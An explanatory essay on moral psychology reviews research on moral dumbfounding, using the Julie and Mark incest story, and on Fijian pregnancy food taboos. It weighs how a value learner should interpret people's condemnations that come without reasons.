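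The researchers asked women which of 17 foods they avoided. More than 87% avoided each of five animals while pregnant: rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle. All five can be poisonous, and the first three are among the most toxic in the area. Few women avoided staples such as yams and cassava. The taboos are a sacrifice, because moray eel and turtle are prized foods and the forbidden species made up 17.3% of the weight of the spear-fishing catch.

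From interviews with 75 women about 269 pregnancies, Henrich and Henrich then estimated how often the women had been ill from fish:

| Period of a woman's adult life | Chance of fish poisoning per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0% |
| Pregnant | 4.3% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% |

Breastfeeding women therefore had about 60% less poisoning than at other times. The reduction was about 30% in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, which are a fairer comparison than the whole pregnancy because nausea puts many women off all fish in the early months.

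The women could not say how the taboos worked. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, report that the women agreed the forbidden foods would harm the baby but not on what the harm would be. They did not class sharks and turtles as poisonous. Henrich's later book, in a passage quoted in The Scholar's Stage's *Tradition is smarter than you are*, describes more varied answers. Many women said they didn't know why they avoided these foods, and seemed to find the question odd. Others said it was custom. Some said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin, or that moray eel would give it smelly joints, but Henrich suspected that they had made up these reasons on the spot because he had asked. Haidt's interviewer heard a similar mixture of answers.

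Almost no one mentioned learning the taboos from her own experience. Most women learned them from their mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, and some from elders or from "wise women" respected for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Henrich and Henrich argue that a useful rule can spread this way without anyone understanding it. If people tend to copy women who are healthy and successful, and avoiding toxic fish makes women slightly healthier, then over generations more women will avoid toxic fish.

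The researchers acknowledge that the figures do not prove that the taboos prevent poisoning. The women were recalling illnesses from years before, and something else about pregnancy and breastfeeding may have protected them. A comparison with women who ignored the taboos would have been better evidence, but too few women did.

The same process also produced taboos that seem to do no good. While pregnant, 37% of women avoided octopus, about 20% pork, and 19% freshwater eel, which isn't toxic. The researchers think some women had generalised from moray eels to freshwater eels because the two look alike. If a learner picked one of these women at random and then one of the listed foods she avoided, the food would be a toxic species about three quarters of the time. That is a high rate for unexplained refusals, though it is partly because the researchers put the most toxic species on the list.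 Asking many women would improve the rate, since the dangerous species were the only ones that most women avoided.

Agreement is not always a good guide. Pregnant women in part of South Africa's Eastern Cape avoid foods including fish, potatoes and peaches, and some blame these foods for ringworm and weak immune systems in children. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* reports that no one has established a link between the foods and the harms.

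### When the danger has gone

The main objection to the tacit-knowledge reading is that the verdict may not change when circumstances do. Suppose playing with matches became safe and the parents stopped minding. If the child tried it four more times without a bad result, her stored value would rise from −7.6 to about −1.8. But the aversion stops her from trying, so the value stays at −7.6. She cannot tell that it is out of date, because an outdated aversion feels the same as an accurate one.

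Communities have the same difficulty. In the Fijian villages almost every woman kept the main taboos, so neither the researchers nor the villagers had a comparison group. If the toxins disappeared from the reef, few women would eat the forbidden fish while pregnant and discover that it was safe. The Scholar's Stage adds that tradition works best when life changes slowly. Where family life is transformed every two or three generations, a custom may be obsolete by the time it has spread. The incest taboo is thousands of years old, and the pill separated sex from pregnancy within one lifetime.

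People can also easily declare a rule obsolete too soon. Henrich's book describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend about a quarter of their day scraping, washing and resting bitter cassava, which contains cyanide. A cook who thought the point was to remove the bitter taste would find that boiling was much faster. Her family would seem fine but develop chronic cyanide poisoning years later. Someone who decides that the incest taboo exists to prevent inbreeding, and that contraception has made it pointless, may be making the same mistake.

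The tacit-knowledge and error readings therefore disagree about the facts, specifically whether the danger that shaped the reaction still exists and whether anyone has identified it correctly. If an aversion was once a good guide but no longer is, it counts as an error. If the danger still exists, the committee member's verdict is useful evidence about real siblings even if it is wrong about Julie and Mark.

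This view differs from the terminal-value reading in what it implies the person would do if she learned that the danger was gone. A Fijian woman with a reliable test for the toxin would presumably be happy to eat a safe moray eel. If she still refused out of respect for her grandmother's customs, that would show she valued the custom itself.

A stored value and a terminal value are hard to tell apart from a single verdict, because a stored value attaches to the act and not to its results. Someone with a stored value against incest will feel that it is bad in itself, as someone with a terminal value does, and may still feel this after learning that the consequences were better than she expected. But if she learns where the aversion came from and still wants to keep it, it has become one of her values, whatever its original purpose.

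## How many people condemn with no reason left

The four readings are all attempts to explain why people keep condemning an act after they run out of reasons, but none of them establishes how many people do this. Researchers who used the story of Julie and Mark have reported figures from 2% to 75%. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about what counts as having no reason, and a value learner that asks people to explain their verdicts will have to choose a definition.

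### The interview repeated

For almost two decades, the evidence for dumbfounding consisted of a small experiment that Haidt, Björklund and Murphy ran in 2000. Cillian McHugh and three colleagues in Ireland repeated its interview, then ran three versions on a computer. They published the results in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), and McHugh's thesis describes the early studies in detail.

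The team interviewed 31 students and graduates about four stories: the incest, the cannibalism, the Heinz dilemma, and a version of the footbridge case in which a man pushes the stranger. In a trial run, people objected to the cannibalism story because eating a donor isn't research, so in the new version the donors gave their bodies for the general use of the lab's researchers. The Heinz story also changed. People generally approved of Heinz's theft but condemned Julie and Mark, so Haidt's comparison between the stories was also a comparison between approval and condemnation. In McHugh's version the druggist has Heinz arrested, and the interviewer asked about the druggist, whom nearly everyone condemned at first.

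The researchers counted participants as dumbfounded if they admitted having no reasons, or if they made an unsupported declaration and still gave no reason when the interviewer asked for more. For the incest story, 10 of the 31 participants made the admission and another 8 made a declaration, so 58% were dumbfounded. Eleven said there was nothing wrong, and only two gave reasons. The dumbfounded share was 35% for cannibalism, 10% for the footbridge and zero for the druggist. Over all 124 conversations, 17% ended in an admission and 9% in a declaration.

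McHugh thinks that admitting to having no reasons and making declarations reflect the same state, partly because people looked alike on video when they did either. Participants smiled for about a third of the conversation in both cases, but for only about a sixth of it when they gave reasons. They also laughed less when they gave reasons. But 18 of the 32 dumbfounded conversations were about incest, while 45 of the 59 in which people gave reasons were about the druggist or the footbridge. The dumbfounded participants may have smiled more just because many of them were discussing incest with a stranger in front of a camera.

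Participants read the same stories and counterarguments on a computer, then saw a final screen that defended the act and asked how it could be wrong. The defence of Julie and Mark was that they had harmed no one. Participants could answer that there was nothing wrong, that the act was wrong and they had a valid reason, or that "Incest is just wrong". Of 72 students, 75% chose the last answer. But 63% chose the equivalent for the druggist, although nobody in the interviews had lacked a reason to condemn him. Many students with good reasons must have picked the sentence because it summed up their opinion, so we can learn very little about dumbfounding from the 75%.

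For the next two studies, the researchers replaced that answer with "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". 20% of a college sample and 16% of a sample of online workers were dumbfounded. When the researchers also counted people who claimed to have a valid reason but then typed an unsupported declaration, the figures rose to 32% and 24%.

### Fifty-three students over a semester

In their third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for beliefs that would give a person grounds to condemn the siblings, and treated her as a candidate for dumbfounding only if she held no such beliefs.

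Their 53 students completed surveys spread over a semester. In the first, 68% said that what Julie and Mark did was not OK, and everyone explained their answer. Four weeks later, 42% chose the view that breaking a moral norm just for fun is inherently wrong even if nobody gets hurt, over the view that it is wrong only if someone does. The students also reread the story and answered two credulity checks, in which 60% could not believe that the siblings' relationship would be unaffected and 68% could not believe that nothing bad would come of it. The delay made it harder for students to adjust their beliefs to fit their earlier verdict.

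Only 14 students both believed the harmlessness stipulations and held that harmless norm-breaking is not wrong. Four of them had condemned the siblings, compared with 32 of the other 39, who had a belief that could justify condemnation. Students who doubted that the relationship would survive undamaged were especially likely to condemn the act. Once the researchers controlled for that doubt, students' disgust at the story no longer predicted their verdicts.

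The researchers then interviewed the four, showed them their answers and, where necessary, pointed out the inconsistency. One woman withdrew her condemnation, and another gave up the view that harmless acts are never wrong. One man explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves. The other man agreed that his answers were inconsistent but changed none of them. He was the study's only dumbfounded participant, a rate of 1.9%.

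One genuine case among 53 people is enough to show that dumbfounding happens, and it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. It therefore matters little that, as Royzman and colleagues point out, the observed rate is not significantly greater than zero. McHugh's group also objects to the interviews, because Royzman's group had blamed social pressure for the dumbfounding in Haidt's experiment and then put their own four candidates under pressure to be consistent. The criticism is fair for the two women. The man who had only been describing public opinion was never a candidate, so three of the 53, or about 6%, qualified as dumbfounded before anyone challenged them.

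In the study's first survey, 20 of the students' answers were unsupported declarations, such as "Incest is fundamentally wrong" or just "Incest taboo". Four weeks later, the students who wrote them were more likely than the others to say that breaking a norm is inherently wrong. This suggests that many people who say "It's just wrong" are stating a norm they hold, as Royzman's group had argued.

Most of the students who called norm-breaking inherently wrong did not seem to value the norm for its own sake. When the researchers asked them for a further reason, 70.8% of the reasons they gave cited bad consequences for people in general. Similarly, breaking a promise may hurt nobody, but everyone would be worse off if people stopped keeping promises. If these students meant what they wrote, evidence about what happens when a society relaxes the norm could change their minds, and a learner that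 recorded the norm as a terminal value would be wrong about most of them. But they gave these reasons only when the researchers asked for more, so some may have thought of them on the spot.

Steve Guglielmo, another sceptic, argues in *Unfounded dumbfounding* (2018) that concerns about harm and purity undermine the evidence for dumbfounding. A woman who thinks incest defiles the siblings has a reason to condemn it, even if she expects no injury and doesn't think that breaking a norm is always wrong. Royzman's questions would not detect that reason.

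### Accepting a reason and relying on it

People can also agree with a reason that played no part in their judgment. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or rationalizations*, illustrate this with two bored friends. John suggests a swim, and Pat says no because changing, drying and washing are too much effort. John then remembers that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded, and Pat says "Yeah exactly!" Pat agrees that the crowd is a reason not to go, but he had already decided against it because of the effort.

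In the same way, a student who condemned Julie and Mark on instinct might agree, if asked, that the episode could end badly. Royzman's method would then count her as having a reason. His group also asked students to write down their reasons, but did not use those answers to decide whom to exclude.

McHugh's group tested 110 people, about half of them online workers and the rest students and graduates. Participants chose between Royzman's two views of norm-breaking, read the story, judged it and wrote down a reason. They then read the counterarguments, gave their final answer and completed the credulity checks. In their final answers, 20 people admitted to having no reason, 22 said there was nothing wrong, and 68 said they had a valid reason. Royzman's exclusions left only 14 of the 110, none of whom had admitted to having no reason.

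The researchers then applied a stricter test for having a reason, excluding people only if they had both written down a reason about harm or norms in their own words and endorsed it when asked. This left 52 people, eight of whom had admitted to having no reason. The researchers counted unsupported declarations as statements of a norm, conceding that point to the sceptics.

To show that their rule was better, the researchers looked at the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the incest. These people's beliefs about harm and norms had not led them to condemn the siblings, yet 12 of them had endorsed at least one belief that Royzman's group treats as a reason for condemning. The researchers count these 12 as wrongly excluded. Their own rule wrongly excluded only one of the 22.

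The 12 show that someone can hold such a belief without condemning the act, but the belief may still play a part when someone else does condemn it. Two people may both expect a boxer to get hurt while only one thinks this makes boxing wrong, and that person's objection still rests on the harm. The fall from 12 to one is also less impressive than it looks, because the new rule requires people to have written down a reason against the act, and someone who thinks the act is fine has no cause to write one. The rule was almost bound to do well with these 22 people, so their results can't show whether it also does well with people who condemn the act.

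The new rule probably counts too many of those people as dumbfounded. A woman may write only that the thought of incest makes her feel sick, and then say that she doesn't believe the siblings will escape harm. The rule treats her as having no reason, but her doubts about the siblings may explain why she felt sick, as Railton's account of feelings allows.

### Boxing, rugby and incest

In their second study, with 111 people, McHugh's group added a consistency test, arguing that a person whose judgment rests on a principle about harm should apply the same principle elsewhere. They asked participants whether it is wrong for two people to do something that could harm either of them, and whether boxing and contact sports such as rugby are wrong. Only one of the 111 applied the principle consistently.

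This requirement is too strict. Hardly anyone believes that every activity with a risk of injury is wrong, and Kürthy and Sousa found that people mostly condemn a harm when they think it is unjust. A rugby fan can consistently condemn Julie and Mark because siblings should not risk damaging their relationship. The researchers accept that people may hold narrower principles about harm, which their questions could not have detected.

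A third study repeated the second with 502 online workers. The table shows how many people in each study count as dumbfounded under each rule.

| Rule | Study 1 (110 people) | Study 2 (111) | Study 3 (502) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who admitted to having no reason | 20 | 21 | 88 |
| After Royzman's exclusions | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Excluding only people who both wrote down and endorsed a reason | 8 | 9 | 52 |
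| The same, but harm counts as a reason only if applied to boxing and sport | not tested | 10 | 69 |

Across the three studies, 129 of 723 people (18%) admitted to having no reason. When McHugh's group applied Royzman's exclusions, 11 of them remained, which is 1.5% of the 723 and close to the 1.9% that Royzman's group found in its own students. The two groups disagree about how to interpret people's answers, but neither has much reason to doubt the other's data.

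Neither group emphasises the result in the third row of the table. Of the 129 people who said they could think of no reason, 60 had earlier written a reason about harm or norms and had endorsed it. Some of these reasons were only declarations that incest is wrong. Even so, by the rule of researchers who believe dumbfounding is real, nearly half of the 129 did have a reason. A learner that took "I can't think of a reason" at face value would often be mistaken.

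### Beyond Western students

In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether people elsewhere respond in the same way. They gave translated stories to students at a Chinese university and English versions to young Indian graduates. They also surveyed, in English, 253 people from 24 non-Western countries, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa. For this last group they replaced the incest and cannibalism stories with two less offensive ones from the 1993 interviews, about a broken deathbed promise and a family that eats its dog.

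The table gives the share of people who admitted to having no reason, next to the share who did so in the Irish interviews.

| Story | Ireland, interview (31 people) | China (42) | India (181) | Mostly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 0% | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Footbridge | 10% | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Incest | 32% | 17% | 18% | not used |
| Cannibalism | 26% | 31% | 24% | not used |
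| Broken promise | not used | not used | not used | 9% |
| Eating the dog | not used | not used | not used | 16% |

The cannibalism story also left 38% of another 123 Chinese students without a reason for their condemnation. The researchers think the spread of these results supports their theory that moral judgment is a practised skill, since anyone might fail to explain a habit. But all the participants were graduates or were recruited through universities, so the results are weak evidence about most people in these countries.

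In India and in the mostly Middle Eastern group, people were most often dumbfounded by the footbridge story. The push kills a man, which is an obvious reason to condemn it, yet between 19% and 26% of people in the three samples said they could think of no reason. The final screen had just presented a defense of the push, so perhaps they meant that they could think of no reason strong enough to justify letting five people die. Either way, failing to name a reason does not show that no harm is at stake. A learner that ignored every condemnation without a reason would ignore an objection to killing from about one person in five.

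The Indian results also show that different stories often dumbfounded different people. No story left more than 26% of participants without a reason, but 49% were dumbfounded by at least one of the four. That figure would have been about 26% if the same people had been dumbfounded every time, and about 59% if the stories had dumbfounded people independently of each other. Some people are probably more prone to dumbfounding than others, but most of those it happens to can explain their other verdicts. A learner should therefore keep looking for the reasons behind someone's other judgments when she cannot explain one of them.

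Religious people might be dumbfounded less often by these stories. Henderson (2024), in *Impact of Religiosity on Moral Dumbfounding*, argues that the experimenters' stories and counterarguments deal with harm and justice, the reasons secular people rely on most, but not with purity and respect, which matter more in religious cultures. If so, experiments on secular students will make dumbfounding look more common than it is. The mostly Middle Eastern group, two thirds of whom were Muslim, could have tested this well if the researchers had kept the incest story. In Ireland, McHugh found no significant association between religiosity and dumbfounding, either among the 31 people he interviewed or among the 72 in the first computer study, but these samples could have missed a modest one.

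### A defensible estimate

Between 17% and 19% of people who answered on a computer *said* they had no reason for condemning Julie and Mark, in each of the three 2020 studies and in the Chinese and Indian samples. The share was 32% in the interviews, but with only 31 people the true figure could be from about 17% to 51%.

This measure can go wrong in both directions. The final screen tells participants that the siblings harmed no one, which may lead them to withhold reasons, as it did in Royzman's interviews. McHugh's group replies that nobody pressures participants in an online survey. But some of Royzman's students said they were following what they took to be the rules, and someone alone at a computer can do that too. The screen also offers no answer for people who have a reason but aren't sure it is good enough. Anyone who claims a valid reason then has to type it, which gives a tired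 participant a motive to say she has none.

The measure also misses people who invent a reason so as not to look foolish. McHugh's group thinks this is common, and cites the silences and expressions of doubt in the interviews as signs that people dislike admitting they have no reason. The number who do this is hard to estimate because an invented reason looks like any other. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023) reports that people also give fewer reasons when something else occupies their minds, so the rate depends partly on the conditions in which people are asked.

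Counting unsupported declarations as well raises the estimate to between a quarter and a third, but that count includes people who gave the rule as their reason. Treating them as having no reason would be a serious mistake for a learner, because someone who says "It's just wrong" may be reporting the value the learner is trying to find. Royzman's exclusions err the other way by treating people as having any reason they agree to, including reasons that, like Pat's crowd at the beach, had nothing to do with the decision.

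McHugh's group concludes that 13% to 18% of people are dumbfounded, which is too high as an estimate of people who really have no reason. The group's final rules give counts equal to 7%, 9% and 14% of all participants, and the 14% depends on the questions about boxing and sport. A fair estimate for Julie and Mark is 2% to 18% of listeners. The 2% is right only if people rely on every reason they accept, and the 18% only if nobody who admits to having no reason has one in mind. The middle rule, under which people must write down a reason and endorse it, gives about 10%.

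A learner usually starts from a condemnation, so the relevant rate is the share of people who condemn without a reason. In the three studies of 2020, 540 people still called the incest wrong on the final screen, and about one in four of them admitted to having no reason. By the middle rule about one in eight had none, and by Royzman's about one in fifty. So if the member of the Scottish Parliament's committee told a learner that she could not explain her verdict, the learner could reasonably suspect that she had a reason she had not mentioned.

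## What changes the verdict and what leaves it unchanged

Asking someone again may not bring out a reason she has not mentioned. Another method is to change something the reason would depend on and see whether her verdict changes too. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark because they might get hurt should condemn them more harshly when the danger is vivid, while someone who thinks incest is wrong in itself has no reason to. Psychologists have run experiments like this on groups, varying the harm people think about, their disgust, the arguments they hear, how much attention they can spare, how often the offence happens and whether it is an accident. The simplest forms of the four readings predict different results.

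| What the experimenter does | Error | Harm-belief | Terminal-value | Tacit-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws attention to possible harm | No change | Harsher | No change | Little change |
| Makes people feel disgust at something unrelated | Harsher | No change | No change | No change |
| Argues that the act is acceptable and gives time to think | Milder | Milder, if people come to believe no harm will follow | No change | Little change |
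| Occupies people's minds with another task | No change | Milder, if people have to work out the harm | No change | No change |
| Increases the amount of the offence | Little change | Harsher | Harsher, unless the rule is absolute | Little change |
| Makes the offence an accident | Little change | Milder | Milder, if the rule is against choosing the act | Little change |

On the error reading, the verdict comes from an aversion that responds to kinship but not to danger. Adding danger should therefore not change the verdict, while adding disgust should strengthen the aversion and a good argument should show people that it has misfired. The tacit-knowledge reading makes many of the same predictions, because a stored value also attaches to a kind of act rather than to its consequences. The two readings differ over argument, because someone whose unease draws on real experience has good reason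 to keep it when she meets a clever argument she cannot answer.

### Naming the harms that could have happened

Stanley and colleagues, like Jacobson and Railton, suspected that people condemn Julie and Mark for running a risk. They asked 238 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that the act could have had harmful consequences and how wrong it was. The two ratings correlated at 0.64 for the incest story and 0.42 for the cannibalism story. In two further samples, one of which judged four new stories, the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.63. The new stories included a man who kisses his grandmother passionately and a hiker who has sex with a dead coyote.

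In five of the six stories that these two samples judged, people's condemnation correlated more strongly with their disgust than with the risk they saw. For Julie and Mark, the correlations were 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for risk. We can calculate from the published correlations that, among people equally disgusted by Julie and Mark, risk and condemnation would correlate at only about 0.18. Among people who saw equal risk, disgust and condemnation would still correlate at about 0.67.

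Royzman's students showed the opposite pattern, in which doubts about harm mattered and disgust did not. But the two teams asked different questions, and Stanley's participants gave all their ratings within a few minutes. The correlation between disgust and wrongness may also arise partly because people often say "disgusted" when they mean outraged.

Correlations can't show whether the risk causes the condemnation, so Stanley and colleagues changed the harm that people had in mind. They gave each of 636 new participants one of the two stories. Half then read three ways it could have turned out badly. For Julie and Mark, the contraceptives could have failed, the sex could have damaged their relationship, and friends and family could have found out. The other half read three trivial changes to the story, such as a holiday in Switzerland instead of France.

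For the sibling story, the average wrongness rating was 5.04 among those who read about the harms and 4.57 among those who read about Switzerland. For the cannibalism story, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11. Thinking about possible harm therefore makes people judge these acts more harshly, but by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The increase may have been so small because anyone who already expected the siblings to suffer would have learned little from the list.

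In this experiment, Julie and Mark are first cousins. The researchers changed the story so that fewer people would give it the highest rating. But first cousins can legally marry in many countries, and worries about harm can affect the verdict more when a story breaks a weaker rule. The same list might have had less effect on people judging a brother and sister.

Adding harm is also a different test from removing it. Suppose a woman condemns incest partly because it breaks a rule she values and partly because someone might get hurt. Reminding her of the dangers will make her verdict harsher, just as it would if the danger were her only reason. To find out whether it is, an experimenter would have to convince her that nobody will get hurt and see whether she stops condemning the act. The harmlessness stipulations were supposed to do this, but most of Royzman's students did not believe them.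 The nearest thing to a test comes from the 14 students who did believe them and also saw nothing inherently wrong in breaking a norm. Three of them condemned the siblings, not counting the man who was only reporting public opinion. That is a much smaller share than among the other students. But nobody assigned students to these groups, so those who believed the stipulations may have differed from the others in many ways.

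### Whether the verdict produces the belief

Haidt told Turiel that people may come to believe in a harm because they already condemn the act. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla (2007), in *Anger, Disgust, and Presumption of Harm as Reactions to Taboo-Breaking Behaviors*, looked for signs of this in three experiments. One of their stories was about a scientific experiment that, depending on the version, did or did not technically break the taboo on eating human flesh. People tended to think that a taboo act had harmed others even when it was described as harmless and involved nobody else. Angrier people were more likely to think so, and disgust made no separate difference.

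In the second and third experiments, some participants did another mental task at the same time. They were just as angry as the others but did not report the extra harm. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla concluded that the anger came first and easily, and that people with attention to spare then thought of a harm to justify it. If so, refuting the harm would not remove the anger.

When participants could say either that the act did actual damage or that it harmed others symbolically, such as by violating their rights, they mostly chose symbolic harm. The students who doubted that Julie and Mark's relationship would survive had a much more concrete harm in mind. People may well invent a symbolic harm to explain their anger at a cannibal and also sincerely expect trouble between a brother and sister who have slept together.

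These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Gray, Schein and Ward, in which hurried people perceived more harm than people with time to think. The difference may come from the measures, since people can rate an act as harmful in a moment but need some thought to say how a private act wronged others.

Each emotion's role is also uncertain. In *Disgusting but harmless moral violations are perceived as harmful*, Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla found that disgust, not anger, linked breaking a taboo to the belief that it had harmed individuals, the community or nature. In both papers the feeling helps produce the belief, but the researchers varied the act and only measured the feelings, so they could not rule out that people felt worse because they saw harm.

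The two directions can also operate together. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, notes that theories on which an early sense that something is bad affects how people see the facts are not strictly incompatible with theories on which the facts shape the final judgment. Schein and Gray's dyadic loop combines the two. Stanley's experiment supports the half of the loop that runs from harm to condemnation, and Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla's supports the half that runs from condemnation to harm. A person's stated belief about harm may therefore be a cause of her verdict, an effect of it, or both.

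### Disgust from an unrelated source

If disgust drives the condemnation of Julie and Mark, people already disgusted by something else might condemn the siblings more. Many experimenters have tested the general idea by giving people something unpleasant to taste, smell or look at before asking them to judge other people's conduct. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined the results of 50 such studies. On average, the disgusted people judged more harshly by 0.11 standard deviations. If you picked one disgusted and one undisgusted person at random, the disgusted one would be the harsher judge about 53% of the time.

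Even this small effect is probably an overestimate. Landy and Goodwin found signs that researchers had published successes more readily than failures, and when they corrected for this, the estimate fell to -0.01. They also noted that many of the experiments changed other things along with disgust.

A newer analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), seems to contradict them. It pooled 101 studies and put the effect of disgust on moral judgment at 0.40. But 49 of the studies were correlational, and many measured how easily a person is disgusted in general. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2022) used data from more than 72,000 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between that trait and moral condemnation. This is equivalent to about 0.47 on the scale that Salvo and colleagues used, so studies of this kind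 alone would produce an average as large as theirs. People who are easily disgusted may also be more religious or more conservative, which could account for their harsher judgments.

Some evidence in the newer analysis does bear on whether disgust causes condemnation. Salvo and colleagues cite two experiments, which members of their own team helped run, that passed a weak electric current through the scalp to raise or lower activity in the insula, a part of the brain involved in disgust. Disgust and the severity of judgments rose and fell together for breaches of moral rules, but not for failures of altruism. Other laboratories would have to repeat this result before it could outweigh the 50 studies that Landy and Goodwin combined.

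Unrelated disgust does not affect moral judgment, which counts against the view that people simply base their verdicts on how disgusted they feel. But a listener may be able to tell her disgust at a bad smell in the room from her disgust at incest. The error reading most needs a test that stops people from finding incest disgusting, and none of these experiments did that.

### Arguments and time to think

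In a study reported in 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave 142 people the story of the siblings Julie and Mark, followed by either a strong or a weak argument that the act was acceptable. The strong argument was a version of the evolutionary debunking argument. Some people had to answer straight away and others waited two minutes. The strength of the argument made no difference to those who answered at once, but those who had time to think found the act more acceptable after the strong argument than after the weak one.

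This result fit the error reading well, because it suggested that many people would give up their verdict once they understood where it came from and had a moment to think about it.

Czech researchers then repeated the experiment twice, after publicly registering their plans. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports both attempts. In the first, whose data Prochazka (2020) published, neither the strength of the argument, nor the two minutes to think, nor the combination made a difference to 347 students. In the second, the stronger argument made 717 students judge the act slightly more acceptable, but equally so whether or not they had time to think. The replications together had more than seven times as many participants as the original, so the original finding was probably either a fluke or peculiar to its American sample.

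More reflective people seem to condemn harmless incest less. According to *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (2014), people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were less inclined to treat it as a moral matter. Differences in politics, age, gender, education and views on sex did not fully explain this. But the researchers did not change how reflective anyone was, so reflective people may have stopped objecting because they thought it through, or they may have grown up among people who argued about such things and disapproved of less.

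The Czech students, too, may have kept their verdict for more than one reason. Someone who values the rule for its own sake, or who expects the siblings to fall out, has no reason to change her mind on hearing how the feeling evolved. Two minutes with a paragraph on a screen is a weak test of whether a person would disown her reaction. People who change their minds about sexual morality usually do so over years, often after getting to know someone the old rule condemned.

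### A mind busy with something else

Reasoning takes attention, so if people condemn Julie and Mark by reasoning about what is likely to happen to them, a distracting task should interfere with the verdict. If the verdict is automatic and only finding reasons takes effort, people doing the task should condemn the siblings as before but give fewer reasons.

Haidt and Björklund (2008) reported the second pattern in a single sentence, which Butterfill (2021) quotes in *Moral Psychology*. They repeated the dumbfounding interview while half the participants did an attention task, and found more dumbfounding but no change in judgments or in how easily the interviewer could persuade people. They did not publish the figures.

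The first published attempts to repeat this had mixed results. *Manipulating Moral Dumbfounding*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, used a memory task as the distraction, and none of its four experiments found an effect on people's first rating of Julie and Mark. In the first experiment, 66 students and graduates read the story, half of them while holding a string of eight letters and digits in mind. After the counterarguments, 64% of the undistracted participants but only 36% of the distracted ones said they could give a valid reason. Most of the difference came from people who now said there was nothing wrong with the act (45% of the distracted group and 15% of the others), and distraction barely increased the number who were dumbfounded.

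In the third experiment, 129 online workers either memorised patterns of dots or had no second task. Among those memorising dots, 53% said they had a reason, compared with 67% of those without the task, and this time more of them were dumbfounded (25% compared with 8%). The other two experiments found no clear effect of the task. In one, both groups had dots to memorise. In the other, a check suggested that the task had not made people any worse at understanding a paragraph, so it may not have distracted them much.

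In preregistered work with 1,686 participants, McHugh and colleagues (2023) found that a distracting task made people give fewer reasons and left more of them dumbfounded, but did not change their judgments. So someone who answers a learner's questions about incest while cooking dinner will probably condemn it as usual but seem to have fewer reasons than she has.

The failure of distraction to change the verdict on Julie and Mark is little evidence of how people reached it, because distraction rarely changes verdicts even when people plainly have something to weigh. In *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, Rehren (2024) combined experiments on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Many of the experiments had distracted or hurried the participants. He found that the manipulations had no significant overall effect on verdicts, even in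 the dilemmas that researchers consider best suited to the test.

Schein and Gray could also point out that, on their theory, people see harm quickly and without effort. If so, the unchanged verdict is evidence only against a version of the harm-belief reading in which listeners deliberately work out the consequences. Most people who expect trouble between the siblings probably never had to work it out.

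### More of the same offence

Someone who thinks incest is wrong because of the harm it does should generally object more to a long affair than to a single night, but someone who thinks it defiles the siblings might consider the two equally wrong.

In *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, Rottman and Young (2019) used the same quantities for harmful and impure acts. In one pair, a person knocked a sibling unconscious or had protected sex with a sibling, on one occasion or on many. In another, a person threw a small or large rock at a farm animal, or ate a small or large amount of flesh from a dead person. In the first study, 177 Americans rated how wrong these acts were from 0 to 100. The larger amount raised ratings of the harmful acts by 14.6 points but ratings of the impure acts by only 4.2. In a second study with 81 people, the increases were 12.0 and 2.9.

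The third study, with 168 people, used tiny quantities. In its scenarios, a man put a drop or a teaspoon of sterile urine into a colleague's drink, or let his sister fondle him for a split second or for thirty seconds. The matching harms included pricking a colleague with a knife and drawing a drop or a teaspoon of blood. The larger amount raised wrongness ratings by 9.4 points for the harms and 4.4 for the impure acts. In each study, participants rated the two kinds of act about equally wrong overall, so the impure acts were not already too close to the top of the scale to rise further.

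Rottman and Young think people treat impurity like contamination, so that a trace is almost as bad as a large dose. If they are right, Julie and Mark's decision not to do it again should do little to soften anyone's verdict, even though it is one of the details meant to make the act harmless. This explanation is less well supported than the result itself. In the second study, amount mattered least for the acts people rated most impure, but this pattern did not appear in the third. Rottman and Young also acknowledge that amount had some effect on judgments of impure acts.

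Defenders of the harm-belief reading can answer that some acts do most of their harm the first time. One night of adultery may end a marriage, and the tenth night adds much less. Listeners who fear for Julie and Mark's relationship may think the same about sex between siblings. This answer works for that case, but it is hard to see how it would explain why people care little whether someone has touched one corpse inappropriately or twenty.

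The terminal-value reading doesn't quite predict this result either, since someone who values honesty for its own sake still thinks ten lies are worse than one. Near-indifference to amount suggests an absolute rule, under which it matters only whether the rule is broken, or an aversion that works like a fire alarm, equally loud for a small fire and a large one. Baron and Leshner found that people with protected values did care about amount, though they often denied it, but most of the values in their experiments concerned damage to people or nature. Whichever explanation is right, a learner cannot estimate how bad a person thinks a long affair between siblings would be by multiplying her verdict on a single night.

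### Accidents

People usually forgive accidents, but several studies suggest that they are much less forgiving when the offence is disgusting. In experiments that Young and Saxe published in 2011, people rated an intentional harm at 6.7 on average and an accidental one at 2.1. When someone ate something forbidden, such as a pet dog, the ratings were 6.3 if it was intentional and 5.3 if it was accidental. People seem to be reacting to the act itself and taking little account of the person's state of mind, as the error reading predicts.

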